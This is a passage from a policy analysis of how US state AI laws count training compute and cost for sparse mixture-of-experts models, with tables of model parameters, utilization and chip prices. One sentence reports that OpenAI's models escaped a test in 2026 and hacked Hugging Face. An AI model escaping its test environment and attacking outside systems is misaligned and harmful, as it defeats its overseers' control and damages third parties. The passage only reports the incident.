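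The table leaves out attention. With the mix of text lengths described earlier, counting attention and full recomputation would bring B's total to almost exactly 10^26 operations before it generated any text. Whether B crossed the threshold would then depend on details that no statute addresses, such as whether the software skips the half of the comparisons that the model doesn't need.

### Counting from the architecture or from chip time

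A developer can calculate the total from the model's architecture, as the examples so far have done, or from its use of chips:

operations = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization (the fraction of that peak achieved)

Epoch AI prefers to estimate operations from the architecture when it has enough information, because an outsider usually has to guess the utilization. A developer can measure utilization but has to know which kind it measured. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to these calculations, distinguishes model utilization, which includes only the useful operations in the standard formula, from hardware utilization, which also includes recomputation and other redundant work.

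Suppose B's developer trains it on 50,000 H100 chips for 64 days, not counting the time spent generating text. The European Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second, its speed for 16-bit numbers without the sparsity feature. The advertised peak with that feature is double. The chips run at 35 percent hardware utilization, but only 6 of every 8 operations are useful, so model utilization is about 26 percent.

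| Peak speed, trillions per second | Utilization | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 989 | 26 percent (useful operations) | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| 989 | 35 percent (all operations) | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| 989 | 50 percent (a guess) | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 1,978 (with sparsity) | 35 percent | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| 989 | None applied | 2.7 × 10^26 |

The first two rows differ only in whether recomputation counts, so a developer who picks a utilization figure without checking whether it includes recomputation is unintentionally deciding that legal question. The fourth row is wrong because it multiplies the doubled speed by a utilization figure measured against the ordinary peak.

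The last row follows the Frontier Model Forum's short version of the method, which multiplies chip time by peak speed and leaves out utilization. The result is an upper limit on the number of operations the chips could have performed. If it is below 10^26, the developer can stop there, but if it is above, as it is here, the developer needs a more careful estimate. The Forum suggests the method for initial assessments.

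None of the US texts prescribes a method. The European Commission accepts either method, but its 30 percent margin is large for B, because B's basic estimate is 28 percent below the 10^26 line.

### Why utilization is hard to guess for a sparse model

Epoch AI estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent utilization. At those rates, B's chips would have performed between 8.2 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so an outsider who assumes typical utilization still can't tell which side of the threshold B is on.

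Mixture-of-experts training makes the guess harder because chips spend more of their time on work other than multiplication. According to NVIDIA, matrix multiplication takes about 70 percent of the running time for the dense model Llama 3 405B, but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Without optimization, sending tokens between chips can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Chips holding experts that receive few tokens may also sit idle while the others finish. The result also depends on software settings. For example, dividing Qwen3-235B among the chips differently and moving activations to main memory raised its speed by 15 percent.

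Number formats add another uncertainty, because a chip's peak speed depends on the format. An H100's peak is twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. In NVIDIA's tests, H100s trained Qwen3-235B with 16-bit numbers at 320 trillion operations per second per chip, or 32 percent of the 16-bit peak. They trained DeepSeek-V3 with 8-bit numbers at 368 trillion, which is 37 percent of the 16-bit peak but only about 19 percent of the 8-bit peak. An outsider who estimated the DeepSeek-V3 run's operations from the 8-bit peak and a typical utilization of 40 percent would get more than double the true number.

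Even these measurements may overstate utilization in real training runs. NVIDIA forced the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, whereas a real router sends more tokens to some experts than to others. Generating text during reinforcement learning usually achieves even lower utilization, because the model produces each answer one token at a time. A regulator who knew only how many chips B's developer had, and for how long, therefore could not tell whether B exceeds 10^26 operations. The regulator would also need the developer's records of tokens processed, recomputation settings and text generated.

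## Which sparse models cross 10^26 operations, and which stay below?

None of the nine sparse models in the table below crosses 10^26 operations if only active parameters are counted, but five do if all parameters are counted. The models that probably cross on either count come from OpenAI, xAI and perhaps Anthropic, which publish too little for outsiders to tell how sparse those models are.

### Models with published figures

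Developers who release a model's weights often publish its total parameters, active parameters and training tokens, which are enough for the standard estimate. The table uses the developers' figures, some of them rounded. It starts with DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, which is now mainly of historical interest.

| Model (developer, date) | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Active-parameter count | Total-parameter count | Side depends on method? |
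|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 | No, below |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, previewed April 2025) | 2 trillion | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^26 | **Yes** |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba, April 2025) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^25 | No, below |
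| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, July 2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^25 | No, below |
| Ling-1T (Ant Group, October 2025) | 1 trillion | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^26 | **Yes** |
| Trinity Large (Arcee, January 2026) | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^25 | No, below |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^26 | **Yes** |
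| GLM-5 (Z.ai, February 2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^26 | **Yes** |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^26 | **Yes** |

Ling-1T is almost exactly the invented model A.

Every model in the table except Behemoth took less than a tenth of the threshold's operations to train, counting only active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes closest of these, but reaching 10^26 would have taken about 340 trillion training tokens, more than ten times what DeepSeek used. The token figures mostly cover pretraining, so the true totals are somewhat higher. But for V4-Pro to exceed the threshold, reinforcement learning and other later stages would have to take more than nine times as many operations as its pretraining.

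The smaller counting choices might matter only for Behemoth. Meta announced it during training and gave 30 trillion tokens as the size of the data mixture for the Llama 4 family, so its row is less certain than the others. Full recomputation would raise its count from 5.2 × 10^25 to 6.9 × 10^25. To reach 10^26, it would still need another 3.1 × 10^25 operations from attention, generated text or extra training.

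Whether Kimi K2.5 crosses the threshold can depend on whether a law adds its training stages together. Moonshot made K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Counted by total parameters, the first stage took 9.7 × 10^25 operations and the second took 9.4 × 10^25, so each is just below the threshold but together they are nearly double it. The state laws add the stages, while the proposed federal rule could be read as treating them as separate runs. Counted by active parameters, both stages together take about 6 percent of the threshold amount, so K2.5 stays below it either way.

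For some models, one of the three inputs is missing. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, so an operation count based on total parameters passes 10^26 after only 6 trillion training tokens, fewer than half as many as Moonshot used for K2. If K3 uses 5 percent of its parameters per token, a count based on active parameters would not pass 10^26 until about 119 trillion tokens. K3 is therefore very likely another model that crosses the threshold under one method but not the other, though its total size alone is not enough to establish this.

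Mistral announced Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 with 675 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active. It said it used 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips but did not give a token count. Running at their full 8-bit peak without a pause, those chips would have needed more than six months to perform 10^26 operations, and about sixteen months at a more realistic 40 percent of peak. The operations actually performed, which are those on active parameters, therefore almost certainly total less than the threshold. If operations are instead calculated from total parameters, the model passes the threshold at 25 trillion training tokens. That is an ordinary amount for a model of this kind, so nobody outside Mistral can tell whether it crosses the threshold under this method.

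DeepSeek-V3 allows a direct check of the two methods, because DeepSeek also reported how long its chips ran: 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. At the chips' 8-bit peak, that time allows at most 2.0 × 10^25 operations. The active-parameter count is 17 percent of this maximum, close to the 19 percent that NVIDIA later measured when it trained the same design on H100s. The total-parameter count is three times the maximum, so DeepSeek's chips can't have performed that many operations. (NVIDIA gives V3's size as 685 billion parameters because it includes a small module that predicts an extra token during training.)

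### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Closed developers usually keep their operation counts secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic partly departed from this practice on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. He added that "in many cases they used considerably less" and that public estimates had typically been too high.

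Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. It does not specify whether the compute figure covers only pretraining. A model could stay below the threshold in pretraining and cross it during reinforcement learning, which also counts under the state laws.

The clarification came from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, links to his message on X as the source for the claim that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. McCandlish had published a longer statement the same day. According to a summary in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, that statement repeats that most of the year's Claude models fell below 10^26, some of them well below.

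Kaplan and McCandlish are probably better placed to make such a statement than anyone else at an AI company, since they led the 2020 study of scaling laws that made the factor of six standard. They presumably mean operations performed, or an estimate of them from active parameters. Their statement still doesn't settle some of the choices that could put model B on either side of the line. Anthropic may or may not have included recomputation or discarded answers from reinforcement learning. If one Claude model continues the training of an earlier one, the figure might cover both stages, as the state laws require, or only the new one. These choices could matter for a model at 8 × 10^25 operations, but they are unlikely to matter for the models that used "considerably less".

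The word "most" also allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out in reply to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having used more than 10^26 operations. He thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, stayed below that threshold. Anthropic has not confirmed any of this, and the guesses are based on little more than the models' relative prices and performance.

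### How outsiders got the number wrong

Nesov had estimated that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations to train its Opus 4 models. After Kaplan's article, he cut the estimate to about a quarter of that. His explanation shows how outsiders can misestimate a sparse model's training compute.

He uses the price Anthropic charges for the model's answers, a profit margin, and an assumption about how efficiently the chips run to estimate how many parameters the company can afford to use per token. He then assumes that Anthropic chose a sensible number of training tokens for each active parameter. His revised guess lowers both the active parameters and the training tokens. The token totals and operation counts below follow from his inputs by the standard formula, and the last row uses his assumption that a token passes through one eighth of the model.

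| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Active-parameter count | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |
| Total-parameter count | 2.4 × 10^27 | 5.8 × 10^26 |

Because the number of tokens is itself a multiple of the active parameters, the estimate depends on the square of the model's active size:

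operations = 6 × (tokens per active parameter) × (active parameters)^2

Overestimating active parameters by 44 percent therefore roughly doubles the operation count, and doubling the token ratio doubles it again. Neither error is large for an estimate based only on a price list, but together they moved the estimate for Opus 4 from below the threshold to three times the threshold.

Nesov adjusted his assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so his revised figure is not independent evidence that the statement is true. He could have reached a similar total with a different mix of model size, number format and chip efficiency. But if he is roughly right, these Opus models resemble the invented model B, which is below the threshold when operations are counted with active parameters and far above it when they are counted with total parameters.

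He also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 through distillation. The withdrawn model-weight control had a rule on teacher models, which the state laws lack. Under that rule, Mythos 5's training could have put Opus 4.8 over the threshold.

Anthropic had corrected an earlier overestimate in March 2025, when it contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, after he published an article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to Mollick's note as quoted by Willison (2025), and added that future models would be much bigger. Those models may well have been much bigger, but a model could take several times as many operations as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still fall below 10^26.

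Outsiders often use a model's abilities to estimate how much computation went into training it. To find models above 10^25 operations from less well-known developers, Epoch AI looked for test scores at least as good as the weakest scores among models known to exceed that amount, such as the original GPT-4. This works as a first filter but gets less reliable as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 beats the original GPT-4 on common tests, but its training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations when counted by active parameters. The filter would flag it, and DeepSeek's published figures would then show that it falls below 10^25. For a closed model, there may be no published figures to correct such an error.

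### Closed models that probably cross

Estimates based on Epoch AI's data put a few closed models above 10^26 operations. Shortly after Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Shen and Lim wrote in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, that the law's thresholds captured three models. These are presumably OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, the models labeled in their chart of Epoch AI's figures.

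The case for crossing 10^26 operations is strongest for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 5 × 10^26 operations, so it would stay above the threshold even if the true number were a third of that. If the estimate were ten times too high, which is the margin Epoch AI gives for its less certain figures, Grok 4 would fall below the threshold, to 5 × 10^25. A model estimated at only two or three times the threshold is less certain to have crossed it, and Anthropic's disclosure gives more reason to suspect that such estimates are too high. However, IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, estimates made by the same methods for OpenAI's and xAI's models may have smaller errors.

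In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI afterward asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to IT之家, McCandlish also said that this incident fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold. If so, a model able to carry out such an attack took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. But McCandlish acknowledged in the same statement that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so his remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's operation count.

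### Why a low count is not evidence of sparsity

Claude models may be sparse, and Nesov's estimate assumes they are, but closed developers rarely disclose their architecture. Even if the models are sparse, that may not be what keeps them below 10^26, because sparsity is only one of several ways to get a strong model from fewer operations.

Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress in general. His published figures, as summarized in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, show that reinforcement learning accounts for some of the gains. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Sparsity therefore can't explain the improvement, which must have come mostly from later training.

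A comparison of two OpenAI models supports the same conclusion. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3, which OpenAI trained to reason through problems before answering, but it scored 137 on the index against 149 for o3. Radar Digital cautions that the companies measure loss on different data and that Anthropic did not test every model in the same configuration. Even so, the 12-point gap is larger than the gain across all three Sonnet models, and the lower-scoring GPT-4.5 is one of the few models that outsiders place above the threshold.

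Better training data also lowers the operation count, since a model that learns more from each token needs fewer tokens. A dense model can stay below 10^26 operations without any of these savings, as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B does, while a large enough sparse model crosses the threshold whichever way its operations are counted. The operation totals for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 therefore don't show whether those models are sparse.

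A developer with a lot of computing power can still produce a model with a low operation count. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That money pays for experiments and for running finished models for customers, as well as for training. The state laws count operations for each model separately, so a company can greatly increase its total computing while most of its models stay below 10^26.

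### How many models do the state laws reach?

Published accounts disagree, partly because some figures are for models and others are for companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets SB 53's threshold, calling it "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". It also says about five to eight companies fall under the law, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Shen and Lim count three models and mention OpenAI and xAI.

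Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with published figures, was already within a factor of three of the threshold, and Behemoth was within a factor of two by active parameters, so the claim that the threshold is several orders of magnitude away is wrong. The claim that no model had crossed it is harder to disprove because it depends on estimates for closed models. For that claim to be true, Epoch AI's estimates would have to be too high for all three models it places above the threshold, and by a factor of about five for Grok 4.

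Brookings could still be right about the number of companies, but its explanation is wrong. It treats high revenue as a separate way to come under the law, when revenue only determines which frontier developers count as large frontier developers. A better reason is that SB 53 also covers companies still training a model they expect to cross the threshold, so it can cover more companies than have a finished model above it. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it considers itself covered, although a cautious company might do the same without being sure. There is no comparable evidence for including Microsoft, and the article omits xAI, which has the strongest claim to be on the list.

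Three was a reasonable count of the models that outsiders could identify as crossing the threshold in late 2025, but it is probably too low now. If Nesov is right about Mythos, Fable and Opus 5.5, Anthropic alone has added several, and other companies have released larger models since. The evidence best supports a minimum of three models from two companies. The full count probably includes models from a handful of companies, but there is no reliable upper figure.

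Developers could narrow the range by publishing their operation counts, but the law does not seem to require it. According to Brookings' summary, the transparency report that a developer must publish with a new frontier model covers the model's capabilities, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of risk assessments. The summary does not mention an operation count. Publishing such a report suggests that the developer thinks the model crosses the threshold, but companies publish similar documents for models that don't.

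Forecasts of how many models will cross the threshold are uncertain for the same reason. Epoch AI projected how the number of models above various thresholds would grow, and concluded that regulators would have to either deal with many models or raise the thresholds over time. Kaplan's disclosure suggests a slower rise, at least at Anthropic, where strong models have kept appearing below 10^26. Regulators could consider raising the threshold in response to Epoch AI's projection, or lowering it to cover models like those Kaplan described.

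All these numbers are based on active parameters only. If total parameters counted instead, the laws' definition would also cover Ling-1T, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, four open-weight models from Chinese developers, and probably Kimi K3. Many of the Claude models that Anthropic places below the threshold could also cross it. If they use one eighth of their parameters for each token, as Nesov assumes, every one trained with more than 1.25 × 10^25 operations, counted using active parameters, would cross.

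## Does a training-cost test change which sparse models are covered?

A training-cost test that applies on top of the operation count can only remove models from coverage. The two bills that had such a test set the minimum at $100 million. That would have excluded Ling-1T, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, because the computing to train each one cost roughly $10 million to $16 million at ordinary rental prices. They would have been excluded even if a court counted every expert and so put them above 10^26 operations.

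Those bills were California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, and New York's RAISE Act as signed in December 2025. Neither cost test is in force. SB 53 never had one, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act*. New York removed its test in March 2026, along with a clause on distilled models, which was the only part of either bill that could have covered a sparse model as small as A.

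### What the two bills required

SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". The late text archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required developers to calculate that cost from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A second clause covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

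An earlier draft of SB 1047 had no dollar figure. It covered a model trained with 10^26 operations, or one that its developer expected to be about as capable as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that dropping the capability alternative and adding the dollar condition severely weakened the bill. His argument has merit for sparse models, because model A could have qualified under the earlier draft by its capability despite its low operation count.

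The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), cited the $100 million figure as evidence that the requirements were not onerous and added that only the legislature could change it. A state agency could reset the operation threshold starting in 2027 but, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, could not change the dollar amounts. So even if the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations to cover efficient sparse models, newly trained models that cost less than $100 million would still not have been covered.

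As signed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "compute cost" as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The calculation used the average published market prices of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". A frontier model needed more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, unless it qualified under the distillation clause.

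The definition was narrower than the one legislators started with. The New York State Senate's March 2025 version of the act counted the cost of all the computing "used in training a model", not only the final run, and did not require developers to use published prices. It also capped fines at 5 percent of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models for a first violation, and 15 percent for a later one. The signed act instead capped them at $10 million and $30 million.

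The act's duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent a total of more than $100 million in compute costs on frontier models. A company that trained one model meeting both main conditions therefore qualified automatically, so the spending total mattered only for developers of distilled models.

### Why "and" narrows and "or" widens

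Let p be the price in dollars of 10^18 operations. A budget of $100 million then buys

10^26 ÷ p operations.

At the break-even price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, $100 million buys exactly 10^26 operations, so the cost and operation thresholds are equivalent.

When a law joins the two tests with "and", a model is covered only if it meets both, so the effective threshold is the higher of 10^26 and 10^26 ÷ p operations. If the computing price p is above $1, the cost test has no effect, because every model above 10^26 operations already meets it. If p is below $1, the cost test exempts models between 10^26 and 10^26 ÷ p operations. When a law joins the tests with "or", meeting either one is enough, so the threshold is the lower of the two numbers. If a law has only a cost test, the number of operations needed to meet it rises as computing gets cheaper.

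| Price of 10^18 operations | Threshold with "and" | Threshold with "or" | Threshold with cost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.70 | 10^26 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| $4.50 | 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The fine-tuning clause in SB 1047 had a much lower break-even price of 33 cents per 10^18 operations ($10 million divided by 3 × 10^25 operations). The dollar condition would therefore have excluded nobody unless computing became very cheap.

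### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 has the best-documented training cost of any sparse model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million chip-hours for the whole run, of which 2.664 million went to pretraining, 119,000 to extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 to later stages. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour for each H800 chip and estimated the total cost at $5.576 million. Counting only active parameters, the training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, so 10^18 operations cost about $1.70.

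At that price, model A costs about $10 million to train, B $122 million and C $245 million. C exceeds both 10^26 operations and $100 million, so a joint test covers it. B exceeds only the cost threshold, and A exceeds neither. The joint test therefore covers the same models as the operation count alone. At an assumed price of 50 cents, C would cost only $72 million, and the joint test would not cover it.

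Fifty cents is a plausible assumption. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked DeepSeek's figures against its own formulas and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. But it assumed cheaper chips, so it put the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure. That is a dollar per 10^18 operations, the break-even price. At 10^26 operations, a model would cost $170 million by DeepSeek's figures and $100 million by the paper's, even though their estimates of the amount of computing are close.

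### What computing costs in 2026

Cloud companies charge by the hour, so a developer needs to know how fast the chips run to convert an hourly price into a price per operation. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* gives these speeds for one sparse design, DeepSeek-V3, which NVIDIA trained on three generations of chip. The last column is the hourly price at which 10^18 operations cost a dollar.

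| Chip | Operations per second | Operations per hour | Break-even hourly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 368 trillion | 1.32 × 10^18 | $1.32 |
| GB200 | 1,048 trillion | 3.77 × 10^18 | $3.77 |
| GB300 | 1,233 trillion | 4.44 × 10^18 | $4.44 |

IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a survey updated in October 2026, found prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour. Even the lowest is above $1.32, so at these prices a joint test would exempt no sparse model that trained on H100s at these speeds and passed 10^26 operations.

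Rental prices for newer chips are less predictable. According to the investor Tunguz, the price of renting NVIDIA's B200, the chip inside the GB200, rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 about six weeks later. At the speed NVIDIA measured, the price per 10^18 operations rose from 61 cents to $1.31. Training C would have cost $88 million if its developer had begun in early March and $189 million if it had begun in mid-April. A joint test would therefore have covered C only with the later start, even though the chips and the number of operations were the same.

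The increase seems to have held. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $5.45 an hour in November 2026 for a group of recent chips that includes the B200. The group also contains cheaper products such as the RTX 5090, a gaming card, so the median is only a rough guide to the B200's price.

| Source of the price | Per 10^18 operations | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | $0.50 | $3 million | $36 million | $72 million |
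| B200, early March 2026 | $0.61 | $4 million | $44 million | $88 million |
| B200, mid-April 2026 | $1.31 | $8 million | $94 million | $189 million |
| Recent chips, November 2026 | $1.44 | $9 million | $104 million | $208 million |
| DeepSeek's assumption | $1.70 | $10 million | $122 million | $245 million |
| H100 from Amazon, October 2026 | $4.51 | $27 million | $324 million | $649 million |

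The most expensive row uses Amazon's advertised price of $5.97 an hour, as reported by IntuitionLabs. At real 2026 prices, the cost for C ranges from $88 million to $649 million, so the statutory phrase "average published market prices" seems unlikely to produce one clear figure.

The RAISE Act did not specify which chips to average over, or whether a large provider's price should count for more than a small one's. Narahari (2026), in *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, reports H100 prices from about $2 to $12 an hour, with a median near $3.39 in one widely cited index. A simple average would therefore depend on how many expensive offers were included. The Act's word "published" could also matter, because large customers negotiate private contracts. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of public offers and surveyed contract prices.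 That is probably closer to what developers pay, but it is arguably not an average of published prices.

Because the developer assesses the cost and only has to do so reasonably, a company near the threshold could have chosen a low figure that it could defend. The operation count is ambiguous too, as model B shows, but its ambiguities arise from what the developer did, while the cost also depends on the market price of chips that month.

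### Paying for idle chips but not for idle experts

A rented chip costs the same per hour whether it is computing or waiting for data, so halving its utilization doubles the price per operation. Suppose two developers rent H100s at $2 an hour. One trains a dense model at 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak and pays $1.40 per 10^18 operations, while the other trains a sparse model at 25 percent and pays $2.25. If the only test were a training cost of $100 million, it would cover the dense model once its training reached 7.1 × 10^25 operations and the sparse model at 4.5 × 10^25.

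Sparse models tend to be on the expensive side of that comparison. NVIDIA says that small experts produce small matrix multiplications, which leave parts of a chip unused. It also says that sorting tokens for their experts adds about 9 percent to a layer's running time, even after optimization. All the experts also have to be in memory throughout training, so a developer may have to spread the model over more chips than the arithmetic alone would require.

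A sparse model need not cost much more per operation than a dense one, though. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with 30.84 million for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B. At the same $2 per chip-hour, Llama's training cost about $62 million. The standard formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations for Llama, so it cost $1.62 per 10^18 operations, only about 5 percent less than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek offset most of the extra cost of sparsity by doing much of its arithmetic in a lower-precision format.

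A cost test is a poor remedy for the complaint that operation counts understate sparse models, because a sparse design that reduces operations also reduces cost. In the same comparison, Llama cost eleven times as much as DeepSeek-V3, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* judges Llama's performance comparable or worse. A test based on cost alone, set at $50 million, would have covered Llama and missed DeepSeek-V3.

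For the same reason, a cost test mostly settles the dispute over active and total parameters. Counting all of Model A's parameters gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which exceeds the operation threshold, but its developer paid only for the computation performed, about $10 million. The RAISE Act's words "cost incurred" and "compute used" point to that figure. SB 1047 was looser. Its phrase "the cost of which" referred back to the quantity of computing power, so someone who counted every expert could have priced all 1.2 × 10^26 operations at $204 million. That reading seems strained, but the RAISE Act's wording avoids it.

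The cost test would not have settled the dispute for a model like B. At DeepSeek's price, B's actual training cost is high enough to meet the cost test, so whether the RAISE Act as signed covered B would still have depended on whether the operation count was 7.2 × 10^25 or 1.44 × 10^27.

A cost test also avoids some of the smaller counting questions. Recomputation and padding take chip time, so they add to the training cost whether or not they should count as operations.

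### Michigan's test without an operation count

Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) contains no operation threshold and defines large developers by cost alone. A company qualifies if it has developed one foundation model with computing worth at least $5 million and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models with computing worth at least $100 million in total. The bill was still in committee as of March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025).

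At DeepSeek's price, B's developer would meet both conditions with B alone, although B's training compute, counted by active parameters, is 28 percent below 10^26 operations. A's developer would meet only the first condition unless it trained ten such models in a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at about $88 million, would fall slightly short of the second condition by itself, but Meta could make up the difference with two models of A's size.

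Once a company qualifies, the bill's duties apply to its foundation models in general, although the company may explain in its safety protocol why some pose too little risk to include. If one company trained both A and B, it would have to consider A's risks as well. If only active parameters count, A is not a frontier model under current state laws, no matter who trains it.

The Michigan bill also uses prices from when the developer used the computing, not from the start of training. A run that lasted from early March to mid-April 2026 would get a blended price. This removes the sudden jump in price between two start dates, but the developer would not know its legal position until training was nearly over. New York's use of the start date let a developer determine the price in advance.

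The result still depends on the price of compute. B passes the $100 million condition only if 10^18 operations cost at least $1.39, so it would have met it at the November 2026 median price but not at the B200's price in early March.

### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure excludes its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The RAISE Act as signed also excluded these costs, because it counted only the cost of the final training run. If B's developer abandoned a first attempt after 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $51 million, and started again, that $51 million wouldn't count toward B's compute cost.

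"Final" could mean something even narrower. Developers train in stages, and a literal-minded developer might count only the cost of the last one. For DeepSeek-V3, the last stage cost $10,000. For MiniMax-M1, a sparse model from the Chinese company MiniMax, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a reinforcement learning stage that took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $0.53 million. That stage followed further pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, which cost about $3.5 million if estimated with the standard formula and DeepSeek's price. A court would probably have read "final training run" as the whole sequence that produced the released model, excluding experiments and false starts, because the narrower reading makes the $100 million figure almost meaningless. The amended act avoids the problem by listing the stages that count.

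The loophole argument in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is stronger here than it is for recomputation. A company might train a large model, use it to generate training data for a cheaper successor, and then discard it. The successor's training run would be the smallest part of the project.

Both bills priced a company's computing as if it had been rented from a cloud provider, even if the company trained on its own chips. DeepSeek did the same when it applied a $2 rental price to chips in its own cluster. This treats owners and renters alike, although the result may be far from what either spent. The definition excludes salaries and the cost of acquiring data.

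For the largest developers, a test that counts only the final training run omits far more spending than it counts. At DeepSeek's price, B's final run would cost about 1 percent of Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that spending goes to serving customers, which no sensible test would attribute to one model. But a final-run test also leaves out experiments, which are part of the cost of building a frontier model.

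### The clause that could reach model A

The second half of New York's definition covered a model produced "by applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. It set no minimum number of operations. At DeepSeek's price, $5 million buys 2.9 × 10^24 operations, about half of what was used to train A. So if a developer had distilled A from C at that price, A would have been a frontier model in New York with only 6 percent of the threshold's operations, even without counting its idle experts. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, A would have cost only $3 million and fallen outside the definition.

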